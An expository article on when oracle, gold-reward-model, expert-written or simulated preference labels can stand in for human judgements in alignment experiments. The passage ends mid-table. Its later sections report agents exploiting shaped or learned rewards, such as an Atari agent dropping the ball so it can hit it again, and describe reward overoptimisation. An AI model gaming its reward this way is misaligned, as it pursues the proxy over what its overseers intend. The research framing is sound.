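# Proxy and Expert-Constructed Preference Data in Alignment Experiments: When They Can Replace Collected Human Judgements

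## How preference data are collected, and what a proxy replaces

Preference data are records of judgements about which of two outputs from an AI system is better. Developers use them to adjust large language models, which are first trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After this early training, a model can reproduce many facts but is awkward to use. In an example from Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large model at this stage was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

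Comparisons suit this further training because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one or state a rule for it. The best-known technique that uses comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one.

Collecting those labels from people is slow and expensive, so much alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) uses other sources. Researchers take the labels from a program, a scoring model or a language model acting as the annotator, or they write the pairs themselves. A proxy is any source of labels used in place of collected human judgements. Whether a proxy is adequate depends on which parts of the usual process it replaces and on the research question. Some substitutions are acceptable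 in an experiment on what training does with a label but not in a study of whether a questionnaire captures people's views.

### One pair from start to finish

OpenAI and Anthropic selected annotators by different criteria before collecting any comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A screening test checked how well candidates handled sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of those hired were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), Anthropic chose crowdworkers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement.

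Contractors wrote the earliest prompts, but most came from customers who typed them into OpenAI's public test page, with a cap of 200 per user. The contractors who judged the answers therefore had to guess what a stranger wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Over 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI's own models then supplied between four and nine responses to each prompt. People can only choose among the responses they are shown, so a grieving user who wants an answer that speaks to their faith cannot express that preference if all the candidates are secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries. Each prompt came with one default model response and three curated ones: two at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as secular against traditional, and one balanced between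 them. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the team sampled responses from 21 language models in the ordinary way, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised that to 60%.

The next step is to decide what to ask annotators. OpenAI asked its contractors to rank responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. When these aims conflicted, contractors were to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Coyne points out that such instructions leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. He suspects this partly explains why they often disagree.

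The interface annotators use also matters. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, contrasts an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which forced a choice, with a five-point scale that allows a tie. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface on which annotators score each response alone on criteria such as factual grounding and safety before they compare responses side by side. Before deciding, they also see an analysis of the user's intent written by the model in training.

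Whatever scale annotators use, most training keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". A full ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Picking one favourite out of four yields only three pairs, because the annotator did not rank the other three responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 such choices into 9,432 pairs. Pairs from a single ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, their scoring model overfitted. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

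The data instrument consists of the sampling, prompts, candidate responses, wording, interface and recording that turn people's views into data. The full pipeline adds pooling, training and evaluation.

To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Other developers collect several labels per comparison and either take a majority vote or keep the percentage of annotators on each side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, describes a recipe that uses three annotators per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. If agreement means the share of annotators on the majority side, a two-to-one split falls short, so only unanimous pairs remain and the data are clean but lack the contested cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues,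 2026) raises a more basic worry, that some recorded answers express no real preference.

Developers also use human judgements to evaluate the trained model. OpenAI's contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. Contractors who had labelled no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, though they came from the same two vendors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that commercial developers keep updating the data, prompts and scoring models and repeat the whole process.

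### From comparisons to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The formula is therefore the same as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

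The model gives each response one score for everyone. A 73–27 split is equally consistent with a population in which each person wavers and one in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. A single label per comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Lambert notes that real preferences also break the assumptions behind a single score because they drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and can be circular in complicated cases.

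A learned reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on each pair. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point below. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the language model can start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable. Overoptimisation is the point after which the learned reward keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. Some writers, including Lambert, call the learned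 reward itself a proxy. That word is better kept for the source of the labels, since a reward model is trained on labels whatever their source.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift, and worked out what the best possible language model would look like. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives a response, and p₀ for the probability under the starting model. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

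−log σ(β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference for the chosen response. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

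Both methods take a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Neither loss has a term for who made the choice, so it is easy to substitute another source for human judgements, and the calculation does not show when the substitute is a poor one.

### The kinds of proxy

| Proxy | Where the label comes from | Steps it replaces | Steps it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | A program computes it from a reward the experimenter already knows | Recruited people, question wording, interface, recording of answers, pooling | Prompts, candidate responses, training, evaluation |
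| Gold reward model | A fixed trained scoring model, treated as the truth within the experiment, scores both responses | The same steps as an oracle, for new labels; any human data behind the scoring model still carries its original collection choices | Prompts, candidate responses, training, evaluation |
| Expert-constructed pairs | Researchers or domain specialists design the responses, the labels or both | Sampled candidate responses, if experts write them; recruited people, their question and pooling, if experts set the labels | Training and evaluation; also recruited people and their question, if experts write only the responses |
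| Simulated annotator | A language model reads both responses and chooses as an annotator would | Recruited people and their interface | Prompts, candidate responses, question wording (now an instruction to the model), recording, pooling of repeated answers, training, evaluation |
| Persona-conditioned simulator | A simulated annotator chooses after reading the profile of a particular person or group | Recruited people and their interface; a list of profiles takes the place of a sample | As for a simulated annotator, with pooling now across different profiles |

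In Lambert's example of an oracle, a model is asked to describe the ocean in all lowercase, then asked again without that condition, and the response that obeys the condition is preferred. A few lines of code can check this, so nobody has to label the pair. The substitution is only partial in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, where researchers curated most of the responses but ordinary people made all the choices. Evaluation needs separate attention in every row, because an experimenter can train on simulated labels and still ask people to judge the result, or can use the same proxy for both training and evaluation, in which case neither involves human judgement.

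How much is lost by using a proxy also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about facts or community standards, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. He places InstructGPT in the first group, and Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Little is lost if designers write the pairs themselves in that case, but doing so when annotators are meant to represent the public defeats the purpose of asking them.

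### Why researchers substitute

The first reason to use a proxy is cost. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that a human comparison costs $2 to $5 and a language-model judgement about a tenth of that. At these rough rates, 100,000 human comparisons cost $200,000 to $500,000. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. Collecting human data also takes recruitment, training and several rounds of delivery, whereas a labelling program is ready to use as soon as someone has written it.

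Scientific reasons for using a proxy matter more in experiments. A fixed program gives the same pair the same label every time, so a researcher can change one setting while holding the labels constant, and another laboratory can repeat the work. Human labelling can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can rehire the same 40 contractors in the same frame of mind. The true score is also unknown with human labels, so when a trained model turns out badly, the fault could lie in the labels, the reward model or the optimisation. An experimenter who wrote the reward can calculate the true score and use it to look for the fault.

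Using software in place of human labellers can also spare people from reading some harmful text. OpenAI's contractors, for example, had to flag sexual and violent content and text that encouraged abuse or self-harm.

### Preferences and values

A preference pair records a choice between two texts, and treating that choice as a statement of what somebody values requires a further inference. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes values, which are guiding principles that hold across situations, from goals, which a person pursues in a particular situation, and from preferences, which rank the options available there. Its example is a digital assistant that answers a teacher's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant declines because the teacher has always declined. The teacher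 would have granted this request, so the assistant got the answer wrong even though its record of past choices was accurate. On this view, preferences are evidence about values but are not the same thing.

Much of the field does not distinguish preferences from values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% worked from principles instead. The first two figures support a claim about "most papers", but the exact percentages are less reliable. The sample grew out of papers citing four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sampling accounts for part of the tilt towards preferences. Reviewers also agreed only weakly on whether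 a paper defined values at all (75% agreement, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their coding of how papers treated preferences was more consistent (86% agreement, kappa 0.47).

The InstructGPT paper, one of the four starting points, was more careful than later work in the field. It said that its procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. A simulated annotator is a step further from a person's values, because it predicts the person's choice, which is itself only evidence of those values.

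## Testing a mechanism and testing a data instrument

An experiment with substitute data can be worth running even if it is very different from the eventual collection of human judgements. The economists Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan (2011) made the same case about public policy in *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations*, which compares two uses of a randomised experiment. In a policy evaluation, researchers run the policy as a government would and assign people or places to it at random. In a mechanism experiment, they test a causal link the policy depends on, even if that means doing something no government would adopt.

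### Cars with broken windows

Their example is "broken windows" policing. The theory is that visible disorder, such as graffiti and vandalism, signals that nobody cares and so invites serious crime. To evaluate the policy, researchers would randomly assign some cities to crack down on minor offences and then count serious crimes. They could instead test the theory by buying a small fleet of used cars, breaking the windows of half of them, parking them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and seeing whether serious crime rises. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo used this basic design in the 1960s, and his study helped inspire the theory.

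The policy (P) is supposed to reduce serious crime (Y) by reducing disorder (M), a chain written P → M → Y. The car experiment tests only M → Y. No police officer takes part, so the experiment gives no information about whether a crackdown would reduce disorder. It is still a cheap screen, because a city may be able to skip the expensive evaluation if broken windows have no effect on serious crime. *Social Policy* (Congdon, Kling and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the argument, says that officials can skip it only if they are confident that the policy would affect crime solely by reducing disorder. If extra patrols also deter burglars directly, the policy could reduce crime even when the car experiment finds no effect.

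A second example, about diet, adds more conditions. Suppose a city is considering subsidies for grocery stores to open in districts with little fresh food, to reduce obesity. Ludwig and colleagues propose first delivering free fruit and vegetables every week to randomly chosen low-income families. If hundreds of dollars' worth of delivered produce a month doesn't reduce obesity, a new shop nearby probably won't either. That inference requires the deliveries to be a stronger intervention than any realistic policy. It also assumes that eating habits adapt quickly, that they depend little on what other people eat, and that easier access never makes anyone eat less fruit.

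Mechanism experiments are much less useful when researchers have little idea how a policy works, or when it may work through many interacting channels. In those cases, Ludwig and colleagues see more value in testing the policy itself or doing more basic research. Doctors first thought statins, for example, prevented heart attacks by lowering cholesterol, but trials found benefits even in people whose cholesterol was already fairly low. The trials established that the drugs worked while their mechanism remained uncertain.

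A real mechanism can also fail when it is put into practice. Smaller classes improved learning in a Tennessee experiment. When California reduced class sizes statewide, it had to hire many teachers, and average teacher quality seems to have fallen, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils.

David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, raised a harder problem in *What are "Mechanism Experiments" and should we be doing more of them?* Evidence for P → M and separate evidence for M → Y do not add up to evidence for P → Y, because the two effects may occur in different populations. For example, giving grants to small firms can show that extra capital raises profits, but McKenzie and his co-authors found that the firms with the highest returns to capital were not the kind that microfinance lenders serve.

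### Two claims about preference data

For preference data, P is the collection procedure, M is the data it yields and Y is the behaviour of the trained model. Each link corresponds to a claim:

- **Mechanism claim:** if data have property S, training on them produces result G.
- **Instrument claim:** the collection procedure yields data with property S.

A team might want to ask 2,000 people in ten countries to choose between responses to contested questions and give their reasons. It hopes the reasons will help a model handle questions that nobody was asked. Here S means that each written reason names the consideration that decided the choice. G means that a model trained on both choices and reasons applies those considerations to new topics more reliably than one trained on choices alone.

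Before paying for the study, the team writes 400 pairs itself, 20 for each of 20 considerations. In one pair, a woman asks whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. One response takes his wishes into account, and the other covers only cost and safety. The team labels the first response as better and gives the reason, "An answer should ask what the father himself wants." For each consideration, the team trains on 15 pairs and keeps five for testing, which gives 300 training pairs and 100 test pairs. The test pairs are all on topics absent from training.

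The team trains one model on the choices alone and another on the choices with their reasons. A third gets the same reasons shuffled among the pairs, to check whether any gain comes merely from having more text to train on. The three models differ only in the thing under test. But the team put S into the data by hand, so the experiment contains no collection procedure and can't test the instrument claim.

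Researchers who write the reasons for preferences themselves cannot learn how often real participants would give unusable ones. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI collected from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. According to OpenAI's earlier account of the collection, they also explained their choices. Some of the criteria they wrote were unusable. People wrote "+1" or "I like this", and one asked the model to be neutral and also take a side. After the team removed such entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

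Ghafouri and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether annotation tasks draw out people's preferences from the question of whether reward models can learn from the resulting data. They argue that the validity of the measurement comes before how to combine answers. A better method of pooling the 2,000 people's reasons would not help if those reasons were unrelated to their choices.

The full pipeline works only if both claims are true, and McKenzie's objection means they must hold for the same questions. Suppose half the team's questions are moral and half are practical, and people give a usable reason for 20% of the moral questions and 80% of the practical ones. Suppose also that a full set of usable reasons would improve the model by ten points on moral questions and not at all on practical ones, and that smaller shares bring proportionally smaller gains. On average, half the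 reasons are usable and a full set would add five points, so multiplying these averages gives an estimated gain of 2.5 points. The actual gain is two points on moral questions and none on practical ones, or one point overall.

### What the team may conclude

Suppose the model trained with reasons picks the right response in 80 of the 100 test pairs, compared with 60 for the model trained on choices alone and 61 for the one trained with shuffled reasons. The team can conclude that reasons this clear, in this quantity, can produce G with this model and training method, but not that people will supply such reasons or would like the resulting model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) limits its claims in a similar way. It takes all its labels from an oracle, and its ethics statement cautions against reading the errors it reports as departures from human judgement.

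Even after a successful test, the mechanism claim needs care, because the gain may come from something other than S. A mediator can have two parts, only one of which affects the outcome, as Ludwig and colleagues describe. The team's reasons may happen to share phrases with the preferred responses, such as "what the father wants". A model could then learn to match words, and the gain would vanish with reasons that people wrote in their own words. Rewording the reasons and rerunning the test would check this.

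If the experiment succeeds, the team can also find out how good the collected data would need to be by replacing a growing share of its reasons with "I like this" and seeing where the gain disappears. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which Ludwig and colleagues count as a mechanism experiment, similarly included insurance plans unlike any on the market, and researchers could use those extremes to estimate the effects of realistic plans. If the gain lasts until half the reasons are vague, the team has a rough target for a pilot with real respondents. The target is only rough because the team spreads vague reasons at random, whereas people may be vaguest on the hardest questions.

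Suppose the experiment fails and all three models score about 60. The team should first check whether the models learned their 300 training pairs. If they didn't, the training run may have gone wrong. The test is also small enough that it could easily miss a true gain of five points, since a score of 60 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The team can conclude that these pairs produced no large gain with this model and method. Whether it can also cancel the 2,000-person study depends on an argument discussed below.

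Mixed results are likely, and they are easy to misread when the model picks the right response in the test pairs but writes the same answers as before when it has to produce its own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explains that a test on fixed responses measures how a model judges texts from one source, while its behaviour in use depends on the texts it generates itself. Results on a fixed set are therefore generally not enough to predict how the model will behave in use. With this mixed result, the team can claim only that reasons improve the model's judgements of responses written by researchers. A failure on the test pairs is also weaker evidence, because those responses may be unlike anything the model would produce.

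In another mixed result, reasons help with 12 of the 20 considerations. This is evidence about those 12, but the team picked them out after seeing the results, so it needs new pairs to confirm the pattern. The result doesn't mean the full study has a 60% chance of working, because the 2,000 respondents will raise some considerations far more often than others, and will raise many that the team never wrote down.

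### When failure on clean data is decisive

The team might reason that its own pairs are clearer than anything 2,000 strangers will write, so if a model can't learn from these pairs, it won't learn from worse data. This is the same inference as in the fruit example and needs similar conditions. The proxy must carry S at least as strongly as the collected data would, and it must include everything useful that people would add. A stronger S must also never make training worse.

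How strongly data carry S depends on quantity as well as clarity. If each of the 2,000 people answers ten questions, the study will yield 20,000 records, 50 times as many as the team wrote. Each record may be worse, but together they may contain more usable reasons on a wider range of topics. The fruit deliveries were more generous than any realistic policy, whereas the 400 pairs are very clear but few. The team can check how much this matters by training on 100, 200 and 300 pairs. If the score is still rising at 300, it is too early to give up. If the score stays flat, the failure is more convincing, although a model may need a minimum amount of data before it improves at all.

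It is harder to be sure that people would add nothing useful. When Hitzig and colleagues asked for criteria for an answer about universal basic income, one participant wanted the model to consider a payment that prevents starvation but doesn't cover every bill, so that people still have a reason to work. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, someone suggested explaining the economics by comparing the family to a small enterprise. A team of researchers could easily have missed both ideas. Human judgements can also contain useful information that a simple rule leaves out. Game-playing programs trained on human feedback have sometimes outperformed those trained on feedback from an oracle.

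Very clean data can even do harm. If the two responses in every pair differ in exactly one respect, a model may learn to look for the phrase that differs and ignore why one response is preferred. That shortcut would be less reliable if the pairs differed in several ways.

Some failures carry over to collected data because both experiments share the step that causes them. For example, the standard DPO loss has no term for reasons. If the team trains with it and never puts the reasons into the prompts or responses, the reasons can't affect the model, whoever wrote them, and collecting 20,000 more wouldn't help. A failure without such an explanation is a much weaker reason to cancel the study, though it is still a reason to lower expectations or run a small pilot.

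### Five levels at which a proxy can match people

Besides asking whether the team's pairs have the right property, researchers ask whether a proxy "agrees with humans", which can mean at least five things.

| Level | The proxy matches people if | In the 2,000-person study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single labels | it prefers the same response in the same pair | It makes the choice that a respondent made on the care-home question |
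| Ranking of methods | it puts training methods in the same order | It also favours training with reasons over training on choices alone |
| Learning curves | quality rises, levels off or falls at the same points as data or training increase | The benefit of extra records levels off at the same number of records |
| Spread across people | its labels divide as people's do, within and between groups | Where respondents in one country split 60–40, its labels do too |
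| Size of effects | it gives improvements of the same magnitude | A gain of 20 points by the proxy is also about 20 points by respondents' judgements |

The evaluation of AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators, puts particular weight on the ranking of methods. Many other checks concern single labels, and even there researchers can use different standards. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts an AI annotator as biased if its probability of preferring one response to another differs from people's. Counting matching labels can favor the more biased annotator. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B. An annotator that always chooses A is biased by this definition and never represents the 27% who prefer B, but it matches 73% of individual labels. An annotator that chooses A at random 73% of the time has the right probability, but it matches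 only 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, of the labels.

A proxy's rate of agreement with people on single labels also doesn't determine which training method comes out ahead. Suppose people prefer method X's answer to method Y's in 60 of 100 pairs, and a proxy matches their choice in 70 of the 100. If its 30 errors fall at random, it will choose X in about 54 pairs. X still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to eight. Now suppose the proxy is biased towards long answers and Y writes longer ones. It might wrongly choose Y in 25 of the 60 pairs where people preferred X, and wrongly choose X in only five of the other 40. It still matches people's choices in 70 pairs, but Y now wins by 60 to 40.

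A score that matches individual labels weakly can also match group rankings better. Hitzig and colleagues turned their participants' criteria into a score and tested it on new responses to 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for a prompt, the score put 75% to 76% of pairs in the same order as the group. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so it helps a team that wants the group's ranking but not one that wants to know how people differ.

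### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have decades of experience with this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome, which range from 20% to 78% depending on the disease and the definition.

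Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that a surrogate can predict the true outcome for individual patients but fail to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery, women with no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other serious events than the other patients. But a drug that clears more tumours is not necessarily a better drug, because differences between treatments in how often they cleared tumours explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on later events (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). In preference data, a patient corresponds roughly to a single pair, and a trial to a comparison between training methods.

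Surrogates can pass both tests. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, recurrence-free survival closely tracked overall survival in individual patients. Treatment effects on recurrence-free survival also explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using recurrence-free survival as the surrogate could roughly halve the wait for results, which is a large benefit when it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die.

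Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can hold at one level and fail at another, and each has a counterpart in preference data. One is that a treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as toxic side effects. Training with reasons could likewise make a model preachy. Respondents would dislike that, but a label about the father's wishes would not measure it.

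Other factors can also affect both measurements. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on the surrogate and to live longer, whatever drug they receive. Similarly, if many test pairs contain one fluent response and one garbled one, people and the proxy will often agree, but that agreement doesn't help in choosing between training methods that all produce fluent text.

The third reason, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors act on the surrogate. They may give stronger treatment after surgery to women whose tumours did not clear, and so reduce the difference in survival between two drugs. A team does much the same if it gives a model extra training because of a low proxy score on moral questions, before people judge the model. People may then rate two methods equally even though the proxy correctly showed a difference before the extra training.

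In the worst cases, the surrogate improves while patients do worse. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from arrhythmia. In another trial, a drug for severe sepsis helped more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised mortality. The sepsis trial resembles a mismatch between learning curves, where a real early gain is a poor guide to later results.

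A surrogate outcome can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani and colleagues, 2013) compared trials that used surrogates with trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients. The trials with patient-relevant outcomes had an average odds ratio of 0.76, where 1 means no effect and lower numbers mean more benefit. The surrogate trials reported larger benefits by a factor of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01), which implies an odds ratio of about 0.52. The two groups tested different treatments, so the comparison can't show that surrogates caused the whole gap, though adjusting for differences between the trials barely changed the gap.

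A weak match between treatment effects does not always mean the surrogate is bad. In *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, a meta-analysis of 12 trials, the effect on tumour clearance explained only about 10% of the variation in the effect on survival. But clearance rates within each trial differed by ten percentage points at most, which left little variation to analyse. A proxy may likewise look poor at ranking methods if the methods being compared all perform about the same.

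A single disappointing trial is even weaker evidence against a surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which the surrogate, the number of cancers found at an advanced stage, was valid by design. The trials detected a significant effect on the surrogate 76% of the time, but on cancer deaths only 37% of the time. If the team's 400 pairs show a clear gain and a small human pilot doesn't, the pilot may have been too small to detect it.

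A proxy can also become less accurate at predicting the outcome it stands in for. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, as more treatments became available for patients whose disease had progressed, the figure was 46%. A proxy that ranked earlier training methods correctly therefore needs another check before researchers use it on new ones, especially if the new methods work differently.

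Manyara and colleagues ask researchers to state that an outcome is a surrogate, justify using it, and consider also measuring the true outcome in the same trial. To follow this advice, the team with 400 pairs would state the level at which it expects the pairs to match human judgements and ask some of its intended respondents to judge the trained models' answers.

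## Labels from a known reward or a gold reward model

In a video game or a robot simulation, a program already computes a reward for how well the player is doing. An experimenter can hide this reward from the learner, use it as an oracle to label pairs, and later use it to measure what the learner achieved. An oracle is also the easiest proxy to check, because people can label the same pairs. Written answers have no built-in score, so researchers use a gold reward model instead, which is much harder to check.

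### An oracle and contractors on the same tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents (programs that learn by acting) on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the agent, while the contractors kept comparing new clips. In the oracle version, a program answered every query immediately by choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

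On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 oracle labels per task nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. The same number of human labels typically did only slightly worse. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels per game often did about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. A researcher who uses an oracle to estimate how many comparisons a method needs should therefore allow for up to twice as many from people, at least on tasks like these.

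A few tasks did not fit this pattern. On the Ant task, with a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than the oracle's. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the learner. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

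Any one of these differences could be due to chance, because each human curve is a single run, while the oracle curves average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. One of the paper's authors also provided the human labels for two of the robotics tasks.

The design also made people's labels more likely to agree with the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards because a viewer can't see torque, and they told contractors in detail what to look for. In Coyne's terms, the contractors were extending the designers' judgement. The results therefore indicate how well people apply a stated rule to things they can see, but provide little evidence about how an oracle compares with people's own preferences. Christiano and colleagues had no reward function for one of the paper's best-known results, a simulated robot that does backflips, so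 they labelled about 900 pairs themselves in less than an hour.

### When annotators try to teach

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found larger differences between human and oracle labels. Their agents first imitated an expert player on nine Atari games and then learned from up to 6,800 preference labels. The two kinds of label led to similar scores in most games. Human labels were better only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

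The annotators in those three games seem to have been trying to help by rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. This is called reward shaping, and it worked on the Ant task. In Pong and Breakout, annotators valued hitting the ball above scoring points. The agent could then sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths don't lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this left agents repeating behaviour that led nowhere.

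An oracle that labels by the game's score never makes these choices, so oracle experiments would not have revealed the problem. Once someone has seen real people overvalue hitting the ball, a researcher can write an oracle that does the same and study the consequences. The instructions may also have contributed to the mistake. In the earlier study, the guidance for Breakout began with hitting the ball with the paddle, and Ibarz's contractors may have read the same text.

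Random errors are much easier to imitate. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and they added errors to the oracle's labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, so both careless mistakes and shaping contributed to the poor result in that game.

All these comparisons measure success by the game's score, which the oracle also uses to label, so the oracle has an advantage. Someone who really minds the character dying might prefer the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge, but it is less likely that anyone would want a Pong player to drop the ball so that it can hit it again.

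Most oracles also score a clip by adding up the reward at each moment. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that people may not judge this way, because they watch events in order and an early event can change how they see a later one. They wrote oracles with a memory. In one task, reaching the treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. These oracles scored whole sequences and did not compare pairs. Such additions make an oracle more like a human judge, but only in ways the researchers thought of.

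### A crowd and an oracle on three tasks

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more carefully. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten feedback rounds, 50 people labelled each of 200 pairs of clips. The team took the most common answer for each pair and trained on 100 pairs per round. The last round came after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The oracle versions used the same learning method and number of pairs.

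The table gives returns as a fraction of what an agent trained directly on the true reward earned over the same steps.

| Task | First-round labels on which crowd and oracle matched | Return up to the last feedback round: crowd, oracle | Return afterwards: crowd, oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 71% | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.60 |

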